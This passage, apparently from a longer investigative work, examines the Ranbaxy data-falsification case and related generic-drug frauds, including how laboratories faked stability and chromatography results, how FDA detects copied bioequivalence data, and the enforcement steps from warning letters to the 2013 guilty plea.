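Inspectors had also returned to Dewas in January and February 2008. They found weak controls on sterile production, inadequate investigation of failed batches, and a lack of proper barriers to keep penicillin-type drugs, which can cause allergic reactions, away from other products. FDA's accounts of its previous visit to Dewas, in early 2006, are inconsistent. In September 2008 its compliance director, Deborah Autor, told reporters that the problems found in 2006 were not significant, according to FDA's *Transcript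 of Media Briefing on Ranbaxy Labs* (2008). When Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013, it acknowledged that the 2006 inspection had found incomplete test records and an inadequate stability programme there, as at Paonta Sahib.

### Wording, backlog and passing results

Ranbaxy first told FDA that the problem was the wording of its procedure for discarding data, and that it had "never thrown away or ignored" any. The verification project gives this some support, since the company could hardly have corrected 122 results from raw data it had thrown away. But the inspectors had reported that the plant routinely discarded raw data, and the surviving readings cover only the samples that Ranbaxy chose to verify. The wording of a procedure also can't explain false test dates.

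A better explanation is that the laboratory had too much work. Pink Sheet's *Time Waits for No Lab, Ranbaxy Learns* attributes the refrigerated samples to an overworked laboratory that stored them until it could test them. FDA's findings support this. Its 2006 warning letter complained that Ranbaxy had too few people testing products for stability (FDAnews, 2006), and Autor later mentioned a shortage of instruments. A backlog would explain why the laboratory tested samples late and tested groups of them on the same day.

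The testing backlog does not explain what Ranbaxy told FDA, because an overworked chemist who tests a six-month sample at ten months can still record the actual time. Ranbaxy reported the scheduled test dates and did not mention the refrigerated storage, and it continued to do both in some filings after FDA had objected. The company also had time to deal with the backlog. Florence and colleagues report that the consultants who warned it of GMP violations in 2003 and 2005 had also found problems with its stability testing.

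In 2013 Ranbaxy also admitted that annual reports it filed with FDA in 2006 and 2007 gave false test dates for four antibiotics made at Dewas. As at Paonta Sahib, the laboratory had done the tests weeks or months late, or on the same day when they should have been months apart. A shortage of staff could explain the mistimed tests at both laboratories, but not the false dates.

According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*, the government determined that the company had also submitted test data for which no samples existed. A backlog would not excuse this. The announcement does not name the drugs or the plant, so this may not have happened at Paonta Sahib.

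Ranbaxy's best argument was its statement in the verification report that all 129 samples had undergone every test the protocol required and that every result was within specification. If so, the false dates had concealed late testing of good drugs. The calculation for a sample refrigerated only after its full time in the chamber shows how that could happen.

But the argument holds only if the samples had spent the right number of months in their chambers, which Ranbaxy had no records to prove. It also covers only 129 of the 239 refrigerated samples. Ranbaxy did not verify the other 110 because they came from studies it had discontinued. A company may end a study for a commercial reason, such as dropping a product, or because the study is going badly. Ranbaxy's published figures included at least one failure, an impurity result wrongly reported as a pass, though that batch may not have been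 among the 129.

### Whether the drugs were substandard

FDA's public statements were more favourable to Ranbaxy's drugs than to its records. When FDA stopped imports from the two plants in September 2008, Autor said that every product the agency had tested met its specifications and that it had no evidence of actual defects. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Drugs Manufactured at the Dewas and Paonta Sahib* facilities advised patients to keep taking their medicine and said that the agency knew of no harm to anyone. The following February, Autor repeated that FDA had no evidence of any effect on safety or effectiveness, according to Ghose's *Ranbaxy falsified drug data*.

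Ranbaxy had already cited FDA's tests in its defence after federal prosecutors accused it of "systemic fraudulent conduct" in July 2008. Rediff reported that a company spokesman called the allegation baseless and said FDA had verified more than 200 random samples of Ranbaxy's products. Eban writes that FDA tested close to 100 during the criminal investigation. When a reporter asked Autor for a figure at the 2008 briefing, she did not give one.

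Even 200 passing tests would be weaker evidence than they seem. Spread evenly over the 30 or so drugs from the two plants, they would amount to about seven samples per drug. If one batch in five of a drug were weak, seven random samples would miss the problem about one time in five. More importantly, a test measures only how much active ingredient a tablet contains that day. A tablet with a year left before its expiry date can pass and still fail before a patient takes it, and only a valid stability study can rule that out.

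FDA's claim that everything had passed is also hard to reconcile with its finding that the acne drug Sotret broke down well before its expiry date. Pink Sheet's *Ranbaxy Stability Testing System Draws FDA GMP Warning Letter* (2006) reports that the agency found "lower potencies in these batches" when it analysed samples after the February inspection. Eban concludes that the FDA commissioner was not quite telling the truth when he defended the agency in 2008 by saying that the samples had met specifications. Both statements could be correct if the capsules had lost potency faster than they should have but were still above the minimum when FDA tested them. Even then, the commissioner would have left out the faster loss of potency, which mattered most to anyone with an older bottle.

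In its guilty plea, Ranbaxy admitted knowing in January 2003 that a batch of Sotret capsules had failed a dissolution test during accelerated stability testing. The test measures how readily a capsule releases its drug. The law required Ranbaxy to report such a failure to FDA within three working days, but it continued to distribute the batch in the United States for another 13 months.

Ranbaxy later agreed to retest Sotret and promised FDA that it would be open about the process. Eban reports that in October 2008 the company bought 12 boxes of a competitor's version without reporting the sale as required, and that employees carried them to India through London. Soon afterwards Ranbaxy submitted new data, which FDA accepted. Some former employees suspected that the company tested rival drugs in place of its own. Eban could not establish what happened to these boxes, however, and generic makers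 have legitimate reasons to study a competitor's product. Within a year Ranbaxy began recalling Sotret again because it was degrading too quickly.

Between June and August 2007 Ranbaxy learned that some batches of gabapentin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, were outside their specifications, contained unknown impurities and would not last for their expected shelf life. It did not tell FDA or start a recall until October. During those same months it sent the agency the report that all 129 refrigerated samples had passed. The report may have been accurate, but Ranbaxy was withholding unfavorable results from other stability tests at the time.

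Ranbaxy also pleaded guilty to selling "adulterated" drugs. Under American law, a drug is adulterated if its maker does not follow GMP, even if the tablet itself is good, so the plea does not establish that every batch it covered was weak or impure. In its civil settlement agreement with Ranbaxy, the State of Connecticut alleged that the strength, purity or quality of some drugs fell materially below what the company had claimed, but Ranbaxy admitted only the conduct in its guilty plea.

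Nobody has shown that these faults injured patients. CBS News' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* notes that the federal allegations in 2013 did not include harm to patients and that any effect on health was unknown. The lack of reported harm is not very reassuring, because patients and doctors seldom notice a weak drug. A patient whose infection persists will usually blame the infection. At the 2008 briefing, a reporter suggested that FDA's system for reporting side effects would probably miss under-strength drugs. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official in FDA's drug centre, agreed that patients could not detect the problem by smell or taste, and said this was why the agency's laboratory tests were so important.

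David Nelson, a congressional investigator who looked into FDA's handling of the case, told Eban that his team had asked the inspectors who went to Paonta Sahib whether they would take Ranbaxy's drugs, and that all eight said they never would. Nelson was a severe critic of both the company and FDA, and the inspectors' answers don't show that the drugs were defective. The available evidence shows that certain batches of Sotret and gabapentin failed tests and that many other Ranbaxy products passed FDA's tests. Ranbaxy's data could not show how long the drugs whose samples had sat unlogged in the refrigerators would last.

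## Checking computer records and finding copied data

At Paonta Sahib, Ranbaxy's laboratory reported test results under false dates. A laboratory can also falsify the result itself, and computer-controlled instruments have made this easier. If a drug fails a test, an analyst can delete the file and run the test again, without forging a signature or rewriting a notebook. The printout supporting the report is then a genuine record of the passing run, so inspectors have to search the instrument's own files to find the runs that failed.

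### Testing a drug until it passes

Drug laboratories do much of their testing by high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC). An analyst weighs and dissolves a sample, and the instrument pumps a little of the solution through a packed tube. The active ingredient and any impurities pass through at different speeds, and a detector draws each one as a peak on a graph, the chromatogram. Software then measures the area under the peak and works out the strength:

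strength = *k* × *A* / *W*,

where *A* is the area of the peak, *W* is the weight of the sample, and *k* is a factor that the analyst obtains by injecting a standard, a solution of known strength.

An analyst can manipulate either *A* or *W*. The area depends on where the software draws the baseline under the peak, so moving the baseline changes the area. The weight may be a number that somebody types in. An analyst at Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, changed the weight of a painkiller sample until it passed, according to the Form 483 that FDA (2005) gave the company. The first result was 89.9 percent, and the reported result was 95.9 percent. Entering a weight about 6 percent too low would produce that change.

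A trial injection requires no false numbers. The analyst injects the real sample unofficially, looks at the result, and repeats the test or discards the file if the sample fails. Slides published by IPA (2023), an Indian drug industry association, use the phrase "testing into compliance" for this kind of repetition. It works because results vary a little from run to run. If a borderline batch has a 30 percent chance of passing any one test, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of six is

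1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88.

Laboratories have a legitimate reason for practice runs, since they need to check that an instrument works before relying on it. But they can use a standard for that, and FDA has objected in warning letters to companies that used actual samples.

### Comparing the files with the reported results

An inspector can list every file on the instrument's computer, sort the files by time and check whether each one matches a reported result. The company then has to explain any run that doesn't. The inspector also reads the audit trail, the automatic log of who created, changed or deleted a record, and when.

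An FDA letter reproduced by Ofni Systems describes a laboratory whose procedure required six injections of a standard to check the instrument before a test. On January 5, 2016, its staff made seven, and the audit trail showed that somebody had permanently deleted the data from the seventh. The six remaining files would have looked complete to anyone who saw only the printouts.

If several analysts share a login, the audit trail can show that somebody deleted a file but not who did it. If the laboratory has switched the trail off, inspectors may not learn of the deletion. Both problems were common by the mid-2010s. DiGiulio (2016), in *Current Trends in Data Integrity*, counted 21 warning letters that cited incomplete laboratory data, often because of trial injections.

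Other methods of falsification leave different traces:

| What the analyst does | What may reveal it |
|---|---|
| Runs the sample under another name | An extra file timed shortly before the official run |
| Deletes a failing run | The audit trail, or a recovered copy of the file |
| Saves a new run over a failing one | The audit trail, or an older copy in the archive |
| Sets the computer's clock back | Times that conflict with other instruments or the central server |
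| Types in a false weight | The printout from the balance |
| Puts a different solution in the vial | Possibly nothing in the computer, so inspectors need a sample to test |

According to the FDA letter published by PharmaCompass, an analyst at Ipca, another Indian company, told inspectors that staff used the clock method: when a test failed, they set the date back and reprocessed the chromatogram until it passed. The last method in the table, which Able's staff also used, is the hardest to detect electronically because the instrument records an accurate analysis of the wrong solution.

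### Able Laboratories, 2005

By 2005, Able Laboratories was replacing failing laboratory results on a large scale. A company called Able, probably the same business, had come through FDA's 1989 sweep without problems. McDowall (2025) writes in *Able Laboratories Fraud Case* that Able had passed several pre-approval inspections because inspectors read the paper records, which looked adequate, but not the electronic files behind them. After a whistleblower came forward, four inspectors arrived on May 2, 2005, and spent 29 days at the plant over the next two months.

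They found the original failures in the electronic data. The form sets them beside the results that Able reported:

| Test | Original result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the drug released by one atenolol tablet (minimum 85 percent) | 30.9 percent | 102.8 percent |
| Strength of a nitroglycerin tablet | 75.8 percent | 101.5 percent |
| Largest unknown impurity in a prochlorperazine suppository after 12 months (maximum 0.2 percent) | 0.73 percent | 0.04 percent |
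| Painkiller ingredient in one part of a powder blend | 238.5 percent | 103.2 percent |

These failures mattered because atenolol treats high blood pressure and nitroglycerin tablets, which patients put under the tongue, relieve chest pain. Staff had also cut and pasted chromatogram headings to make the injections appear to be in sequence.

The false data led FDA to relax a requirement. In March 2004 Able asked FDA to let it stop testing whether the ingredients of one painkiller were evenly mixed. It omitted failing initial results for 12 batches from the supporting data, and FDA approved the request that September. By the end of the 2005 inspection, Able had recalled all 3,184 batches of its products and withdrawn at least five applications.

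McDowall writes that Able's audit trail was on from the start and that nobody could disable it, so the evidence had been available for years. Able's quality staff did not review the audit trail, and by McDowall's account neither did FDA. He is a columnist writing twenty years later, and the Form 483 does not discuss earlier visits. But the form shows that Able was reporting false results to FDA by November 2002, so an inspector who checked the electronic files after that could have found some of them.

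Former quality control employees later admitted to a "secret project", directed from the top of the company, to forge data in laboratory notebooks, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Cites Able For Failing To Reject Out-Of-Specification Drugs, Altering Data*. FDA rewrote its instructions for pre-approval inspections in 2010 and made a data integrity audit one of their three objectives. McDowall says FDA delayed the start until May 2012 to train its inspectors.

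### Wockhardt, Sun and Ranbaxy's Toansa plant

The retrained inspectors soon found trial injections at several Indian companies. In July 2013 they visited two Wockhardt plants in western India, Waluj and Chikalthana, where analysts had no individual logins. According to FDA's warning letter that November, summarised in BioPharm International's *Wockhardt Receives FDA Warning Letter* (2013), analysts ran unofficial tests on at least four products and apparently disguised them by labelling the samples as standards. Gaffney's *In Second Warning Letter to Wockhardt* (2013) reports that one batch failed its trial and passed the official test shortly afterwards.

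Wockhardt's managers confirmed that the company had deleted trial files as part of an internal audit after FDA inspected Waluj in March 2013. Such an audit should have preserved the files and investigated them. Earlier that year FDA had also accused the company of physically destroying evidence. When an investigator noticed some unlabelled vials, an analyst began emptying them into a sink.

FDA inspected Sun Pharmaceutical's plant at Karkhadi, in Gujarat, from November 13 to 16, 2013. Sun had bought what remained of Able in 2005 and would buy Ranbaxy in 2014. BioSpace's *FDA Slams Sun Pharmaceutical Industries Ltd For Continued Violations At Plant* (2014) reproduces the resulting warning letter. On August 26, 2011, an employee ran a trial on samples due for their 12-month stability test, then deleted the files. The laboratory reported impurities within the limit in the official test the next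 day, but the trial data had exceeded it several times. Inspectors could connect the two runs because staff had named the trial samples with the last three digits of the batch numbers. In another stability study, the laboratory had tested one sample six times and deleted all the data.

The inspectors found 5,301 deleted chromatograms on a single computer that ran two instruments. FDA wrote that many were trial injections of batches, and some of the rest may have been standards or blanks, so the deleted files were not necessarily all failures. Sun's own investigation identified 47 apparent trials that had failed, and the company had shipped some of those batches to the United States.

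Sun's instruments for gas chromatography, a related method for substances that vaporise easily, had no audit trail. The software numbered files in order but reused the name of a deleted file for the next run, so an analyst could delete the seventh file, run the test again and get a new seventh file with no gap in the sequence. Inspectors found deleted files with the same names as official ones but different times and data. For one raw material, they asked Sun's staff to calculate the result from a deleted run, and the result was a failure.

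Ranbaxy was already under its consent decree when inspectors visited its Toansa plant, which made active ingredients. In their Form 483 of January 11, 2014, they wrote that staff were overwriting raw data files "until acceptable results are achieved", as Gaffney (2014) reported in *Do Indian Companies Have a Chronic Data Falsification Problem?* The inspectors found numerous examples in about five months of archived data, but there was too much data for them to count every case. Staff could also delete files without leaving any evidence of a test. FDA barred the plant's products twelve days later and said that workers had retested failed materials to get acceptable results, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA prohibits Ranbaxy's Toansa, India facility from producing and distributing drugs*.

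Unlike FDA, European regulators announced in June 2014 that they had found no serious issues at Toansa, according to Gaffney's *As EMA Gives Ranbaxy Facility Banned by FDA the All-Clear* (2014). They may have looked at different records or judged the same faults less severely. FDA's finding is still hard to dismiss because it rests on files its inspectors saw in the archive.

Companies did not always stop running trial injections when FDA objected. Managers at the drug maker Apotex said that the injections had ended in February 2014, but inspectors found evidence in May that they were continuing, as Gaffney (2015) reported in *FDA Chides Two More Indian Drug Manufacturers for Potential Testing Fraud*. McDowall describes analysts who use less obvious methods, such as aborting a run after one or two injections, blaming an instrument fault, or making the standards fail so that they can cancel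 unwelcome results. Instruments do break down, so an inspector has to check the repair log before treating a cancelled run as fraud.

### FDA's data integrity guidance

The American GMP rules do not mention audit trails. McDowall writes that, starting with Able, FDA interpreted an older requirement for a second person to review the original laboratory records as covering audit trails too. FDA set out its position in *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a question-and-answer guidance that replaced a 2016 draft (Mezher, *Data Integrity Q&A*, 2018). The guidance is not binding, but much of it explains regulations that are.

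Under the guidance, a company must keep electronic data to the same standard as paper. It must also keep the information needed to interpret a result, such as when the test took place, who ran it and on which instrument. A printed chromatogram omits some of this information, and a reader can't reprocess it to see how the analyst drew the baseline. A temporary copy made in case the computer crashes does not count as a backup.

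Under the guidance, a company may disregard a failing test only if it has a documented, scientifically sound reason. Even then, the batch record must include the original result and the investigation that justified setting it aside. An inspector can therefore cite a missing result as a violation without proving why the analyst deleted it.

FDA still listed the 2018 version as final in June 2026. It covers manufacturing, so the agency wrote a separate document for studies in volunteers. That document, *Data Integrity for In Vivo Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Studies* (2024), was still a draft in April 2026.

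### Results that match too well

Sometimes the reported numbers suggest that a laboratory invented them. People absorb and eliminate drugs at different rates, so two volunteers should not have the same drug level in their blood at every hour. WHO found matching results like these at Vimta, and Eban writes that they looked "as if xeroxed". Her account comes from people who read WHO's letter to Ranbaxy, and she does not say how many patients were involved.

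Vimta's technical director told Eban that the company had carried out the studies as required. He said the studies were not intended for use outside India and that Ranbaxy had submitted them elsewhere without Vimta's knowledge. That may explain how the results reached WHO, but it doesn't explain why different patients had identical results.

In 2004, Kathy Spreen, the physician in Ranbaxy's American office, noticed another kind of match while preparing slides on the company's version of the diabetes drug metformin. Its curve of drug levels in the blood was identical to the brand's. At first she was impressed. About a month later she found the same thing with the acne drug Sotret and began to suspect that somebody had made up the data.

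A company can get a close match by secretly testing the brand-name drug against itself, but even then the curves should differ a little. In a study of 24 volunteers with 20 percent within-person variation, the average levels from two rounds of the same drug would typically be about 5 percent apart. A gap that small can be invisible on a small graph. Spreen needed the underlying data to settle the question, but her colleagues never sent it.

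### Searching for copied profiles

FDA's reviewers now search for such matches by computer. Each volunteer's results form a profile, a list of drug concentrations at set times after the dose. In this invented example, the concentrations are in nanograms per millilitre:

| Hours after dose | Volunteer A | Volunteer B | Volunteer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 114 | 64 |
| 2 | 240 | 236 | 171 |
| 4 | 187 | 189 | 226 |
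| 8 | 83 | 82 | 118 |
| 12 | 31 | 31 | 52 |

One simple measure is the average percentage difference from A, ignoring direction. B's five differences are 1.8, 1.7, 1.1, 1.2 and 0 percent, an average of about 1 percent. C's average is about 40 percent. A and B are suspiciously close, since measuring the same person's blood twice could easily produce a larger difference.

A forger might avoid an exact match by multiplying A's whole profile by 1.2, which gives 134, 288, 224, 100 and 37. The average difference is now 20 percent, but the ratio is almost constant, so a reviewer can detect the copy by comparing the shapes of the curves. Diluting a real blood sample has a similar effect. *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026), a presentation by an official in FDA's bioequivalence office, lists suspected dilution, unusually similar profiles and questionable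 repeat tests among the warning signs. The slides do not name the software or specify how similar two profiles must be for it to flag them.

### Studies that FDA rejected

Ren describes a study of 86 volunteers in two groups, who took their doses a week apart at the same clinic. The peak level of the copy was 2.86 times that of the brand in the first group of 30, and 0.32 times in the other 56. These ratios are close to reciprocals, as one would expect if somebody had swapped the two products or their blood samples in one group. Such a swap could be an honest mistake, but whichever group had the correct labels, the copy would have fallen far outside the permitted range. The applicant did not explain the difference and proposed to repeat the study at another laboratory.

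Reviewers also found pairs of volunteers in different groups whose profiles overlapped. FDA inspectors then found a laboratory notebook that listed pairs with nearly identical profiles. Ren does not say who kept the notebook or why, but the list suggests that someone at the laboratory knew about the matches.

FDA next examined every generic application that relied on the laboratory. Reviewers found no similar patterns in studies of the same drugs at other sites. They also noticed that some drugs had failed in larger studies elsewhere but passed in smaller ones at this laboratory, even though a smaller study has a wider confidence interval and so is harder to pass. FDA decided that it could not trust the laboratory's data and told companies to repeat their studies elsewhere.

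Another case of copied data involved drugs applied to the skin. For some of these drugs, a laboratory measures how quickly the generic and brand-name versions pass through pieces of donated skin. FDA found nearly identical results for different donors in two companies' applications, both tested at the same laboratory. Either company could have missed this even after checking its own study carefully, because it would not have had the other's data, but FDA had both applications and could compare them.

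Ren does not name these laboratories or date the cases. The same presentation lists six laboratories about which FDA has issued public notices: Cetero in Houston (2011), Semler in Bangalore (2016), Panexcell in Mumbai and Synchron in Ahmedabad (both 2021), Synapse in Pune (2024) and Raptim in Mumbai (2025). The list does not include how FDA discovered each problem, so it can't show how often a search for copied profiles exposed a laboratory.

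### False alarms and better forgeries

A large study contains so many possible pairs that a few may match by chance. If 86 volunteers each take both products, they produce 172 profiles and

172 × 171 / 2 = 14,706 pairs.

Suppose that one in 10,000 pairs of genuine profiles is similar enough to trigger a warning. A study of this size with no copied data would then produce one or two warnings on average. If reviewers pooled ten such studies of the same drug and compared every profile with every other, they would expect about 148 warnings. Profiles also vary less for some drugs than for others, so FDA compares a study with other laboratories' studies of the same drug. Ren does not report a false-alarm rate for the agency's software.

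A more careful forger could add realistic random variation to each copied number, and the profiles would no longer match closely. A laboratory that gives volunteers the brand-name drug instead of the generic produces no duplicates, because every measurement comes from real blood. Searches for matching profiles are therefore best at catching people who copied data hastily or never expected anyone to compare the profiles.

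Matching data do not show how the match arose, so FDA asks the applicant for an explanation and may order a for-cause inspection. If the laboratory has discarded its raw data, inspectors may never be able to prove fraud. FDA had insisted on proof of fraud when Thakur questioned an approval in 2005, but in the two cases Ren describes, it acted once it could no longer rely on the data. It changed the rating of generics already on the market to "BX", which means it considers their equivalence to the brand unproven, and left it to the companies to show with new studies that their drugs worked as the brand did.

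## From an inspector's finding to a ban

The Paonta Sahib plant could keep shipping drugs to the United States after FDA's inspectors left in February 2006. Inspectors report what they find, but FDA's compliance staff decide how to respond, and the strongest measures also require prosecutors and a judge. The guilty plea in Ranbaxy's case came more than seven years after the inspection.

### The measures in order

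FDA and the Justice Department used six measures against Ranbaxy. The last column shows the number of months since the inspection began on February 20, 2006.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves on sale | What the government needs | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 483 | Nothing | Everything | Inspectors' observations | Under 1 |
| Warning letter | Nothing already approved, though FDA may hold back new approvals | Everything | FDA's conclusion that the firm broke the rules | 4 |
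| Import alert | New shipments from the listed plants | Stock already in the country, and drugs from other plants | An inspection that found GMP violations | 31 |
| AIP | Scientific review of applications that rely on suspect data | Approved drugs, unless FDA separately withdraws approval | A pattern of wrongful conduct that puts the data in doubt | 36 |
| Consent decree | Whatever the order covers | Drugs from plants outside the order | The firm's agreement and a judge's approval | 71 |
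| Prosecution | Nothing directly, though a conviction can lead to a ban on new applications | Everything | Proof of a crime, or a guilty plea | 87 |

With its June 2006 warning letter, FDA put a hold on new applications for drugs from Paonta Sahib. But as Eban points out, the hold did not affect drugs already on the market or applications from Ranbaxy's other plants. In December 2009 FDA sent Ranbaxy another warning letter, about its plant in Gloversville, New York, which had released drugs containing unexplained black particles. The agency wrote that the company's attempts at "global corrections" after earlier actions had been inadequate.

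The 2008 import alert, which covered more than 30 drugs, was the first measure that kept any of Ranbaxy's existing drugs out of the country. FDA can issue an import alert without finding a defective drug. Rediff (2013) quotes the standard from a later alert against Ranbaxy, which requires only that an inspection has shown that the firm is not following GMP. When FDA announced the 2008 alert, it said that it was not removing anything from the market, so pharmacists could keep selling the stock they had.

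### New powers after the 1989 scandal

FDA had no Application Integrity Policy (AIP) when it began its sweep of generic makers in 1989. It wrote the policy because one discovery of fraud kept leading to another. By July 1991, investigators had found that four FDA employees had taken illegal payments and that eleven generic companies had falsified data, according to the policy itself, *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991).

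Companies that commented on the draft wanted FDA to suspect only the applications in which it had found something false. FDA refused, and gave its reasons that September in *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991). It said that every company that had paid off FDA staff had also submitted fraudulent data. In most cases where FDA found fraud or discrepancies in one application, it later found them in others from the same firm.

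Several commenters also asked for a hearing before FDA suspended a review. FDA answered that checking whether data are genuine before reviewing them is not a punishment, so no hearing was necessary. One commenter objected that suspending every application from a suspect firm amounted to banning the firm, which FDA had no legal power to do. FDA replied that a suspension delays a decision but does not rule out approval. That is legally true, but a generic maker that expects to be first to market can lose most of a drug's value through delay alone.

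Another commenter thought the policy too lenient and wanted FDA to bar repeat offenders from winning any approvals. FDA said it lacked the authority because Congress had failed to pass a bill to grant it. Congress granted that authority in the Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992. FDA can now bar people convicted of crimes connected with drug approval from working for drug companies, and bar convicted companies from submitting applications. Unlike the AIP, this process, called debarment, requires a conviction, so FDA can seldom use it while a case is still developing.

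In his oral history for FDA, Ritz said a company that knowingly hired a debarred person could have all its applications suspended. He doubted FDA could enforce this. When he retired at the end of 1999, he was not sure the agency had an effective way to check whom companies employed.

Congress also changed who investigated crimes. Before the scandal, FDA investigators had only limited authority in criminal cases, which formally belonged to the Inspector General of FDA's parent department. Ritz recalled that Dingell was astonished to learn that FDA had no criminal investigators, and that Congress pressed the agency until it created the Office of Criminal Investigations. He said that FDA hired the office's director in about 1992 and that the office began with six field offices and fewer than 100 people.

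Ritz worked alongside the new office but did not belong to it. He thought its agents were far better equipped than FDA's ordinary inspectors had ever been. But he said few of them understood drug manufacturing or wanted to spend months reading batch records, and he predicted that investigations of false applications would fade away. His view may have been influenced by the considerable resentment he described between the agents and the inspectors. The Ranbaxy case, which became public six years after he spoke, shows that FDA had not given up on such investigations.

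### How the AIP shifts the burden of proof

In an ordinary review, FDA staff treat an applicant's data as genuine unless they have a reason to think otherwise, and it is up to them to find any fraud. Under the AIP, they suspend the scientific review until they have carried out a validity assessment to determine whether the data are real. If doubts remain, FDA will not approve the application, even if nobody has proved that the company lied.

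The company has to do most of the work of restoring trust. FDA expects it to:

- cooperate with federal investigations;
- identify everyone who was or may have been involved, and remove them from any authority over matters that FDA regulates;
- conduct an internal review, with outside consultants, to find every wrongful act connected with its applications;
- commit in writing to a plan for preventing a recurrence.

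FDA then inspects the company again and looks for positive evidence that its data are reliable.

To invoke the policy, FDA must show a pattern or practice of wrongful conduct that raises a significant question about the data, but it does not need to show intent. FDA explained in its 1991 notice that sloppiness and innocent mistakes can also make data unreliable, so a pattern of errors on important points may be enough. At Ranbaxy, this meant FDA did not have to prove that staff had entered false test dates deliberately, which it and the company could have argued about for years.

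A company usually cannot save an application by replacing its false data with true data. In its February 2009 letter, FDA reminded Ranbaxy that it should submit the replacement data in a new application that identifies what was false in the old one and includes a certification from the chief executive or another top official. This can be expensive for a generic maker, because a new application has a later filing date and the company may lose its claim to 180 days of exclusivity.

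Eban's statement that under the AIP "the onus had flipped" from FDA to Ranbaxy is right for drugs awaiting approval, but much less so for drugs already on sale. FDA still has to follow the procedures set by law to withdraw an existing approval. It can ask for a recall or new tests, but the policy gives it no power to order either. FDA can also keep reviewing a pending application when that is clearly in the interest of public health.

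Since 2006, FDA had held up new drugs that Ranbaxy planned to make at Paonta Sahib. The AIP instead applied to drugs that relied on data from Paonta Sahib, wherever they were made. According to FDA (2009), these included certain drugs made in the United States. Ranbaxy's shares fell 18 percent in response, and Malvinder Singh stepped down as chief executive within three months.

### The 2007 search and the Parexel audits

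FDA's criminal investigators were investigating Ranbaxy well before the import alert. On February 14, 2007, police cars surrounded the company's American headquarters in Princeton while agents with a warrant took away its computers. Ranbaxy said it was surprised, knew of no wrongdoing and was cooperating. Investigators later stopped some of its executives at American airports for questioning.

David Nelson, the congressional investigator, called FDA that day to ask about the search. By his account, an assistant commissioner assured the committee that the search had nothing to do with drug quality or manufacturing, so he assumed it concerned accounting fraud and put the matter aside. He later said FDA had deceived the committee. Investigators often have good reason to keep a criminal inquiry secret, since suspects who know what evidence agents are looking for can destroy it. But if Nelson's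 account is accurate, the secrecy also kept Congress, for another year and a half, from asking why Ranbaxy's drugs were still on sale.

Ranbaxy was still withholding audits by its consultant, Parexel, from FDA, claiming they were confidential. In early July 2008 the US Attorney's office in Baltimore asked a federal court to make the company hand them over. Prosecutors alleged in the motion that the violations at Paonta Sahib were still putting adulterated drugs on the American market "with the intent to defraud or mislead."

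An audit can help prosecutors because it may show what managers knew and when. If a consultant warned them about false test dates one year and they filed more the next, they will find it harder to claim ignorance. The consultants' warnings of 2003 and 2005, which Ranbaxy admitted in its plea, are evidence of this kind.

Under the AIP, once a company begins the internal review that the policy calls for, its consultants' reports should go to FDA and the company at the same time. But FDA did not invoke the AIP against Ranbaxy until 2009, and the policy is not legally binding. One argument for letting an honest company keep its audits private is that managers who expect to hand over every report may order fewer of them or ask for less in writing. That argument is much weaker when a company cites its own improvements to persuade FDA to lift a restriction.

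The motion had a larger effect than the audits because it made the government's suspicions of fraud public. Congress soon began investigating why FDA had let Ranbaxy keep selling its drugs, and FDA issued the import alert that September. Three weeks before the motion, Singh and his brother had announced that they were selling their 34 percent stake in the company to the Japanese drug maker Daiichi Sankyo for $2 billion. Singh said in July that a multinational and an Indian company were working together to bring down Ranbaxy's share price. He has denied any impropriety.

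### The consent decree and the guilty plea

FDA sent Ranbaxy a draft consent decree in August 2010. The company took about six months to request changes and signed on December 20, 2011, according to Press Trust of India's *Ranbaxy files consent decree with US court*. The Justice Department filed the decree the following month.

FDA's *Department of Justice files consent decree of permanent injunction against Ranbaxy* lists four plants at which Ranbaxy could no longer make drugs for the United States until they met American standards. Three of them, Paonta Sahib, Batamandi and Dewas, had been under the import alert since 2008, and Ranbaxy had already closed the fourth, Gloversville. The ban on production therefore changed little at first. Other terms had more effect:

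- Ranbaxy had to hire outside experts to audit the applications that relied on data from the three Indian plants, and to withdraw any that contained untrue statements of material fact.
- It had to set up an office of data reliability to audit every future application before filing it.
- It gave up any exclusivity on three pending generics, and stood to lose it on several more if it missed its deadlines.
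- It agreed to pay up to $3 million for each untrue statement in an application, with a limit of $30 million a year.
- FDA could extend the decree to any other Ranbaxy plant where an inspection found violations.

As the Department of Justice pointed out, a company that breaks a consent decree is also in contempt of court, so the government had a quicker remedy than starting a new case. By August 2012, FDA had withdrawn 27 Ranbaxy applications at the company's request (Gaffney, 2012, *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations*). Not all of them necessarily contained false data, since a company may also drop an application that is no longer worth the cost of an audit.

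The criminal case ended in May 2013, when Ranbaxy USA, a subsidiary, pleaded guilty to one count of selling adulterated drugs, two of failing to file required reports and four of making false statements. The company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims. This was then the largest drug safety settlement with a generic maker, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013).

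Whether $500 million is enough to deter fraud depends on how likely a company thinks it is to get caught. Florence and colleagues report that Ranbaxy and the government put the company's gain from the crimes at $100 million. If a company cares only about money, fraud stops paying when

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain. With a penalty of $500 million and a gain of $100 million, *p* has to exceed one in five. But the civil settlement covered more years and more conduct than the criminal charges did. On the criminal penalties alone, *p* would have to exceed two in three, which seems optimistic for plants that FDA rarely visited.

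The calculation also holds only if the people who gain from the fraud are penalized for it. But the Singh brothers sold their Ranbaxy shares in 2008, and by 2013 Daiichi Sankyo was the majority owner.

Florence and colleagues note that felony convictions like Ranbaxy's normally lead to debarment and to exclusion from federal health programmes. They thought the effect on Ranbaxy was unclear because Daiichi Sankyo had bought the company. The guilty plea also came from a subsidiary, not the Indian parent that ran the plants.

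### Mohali and Toansa

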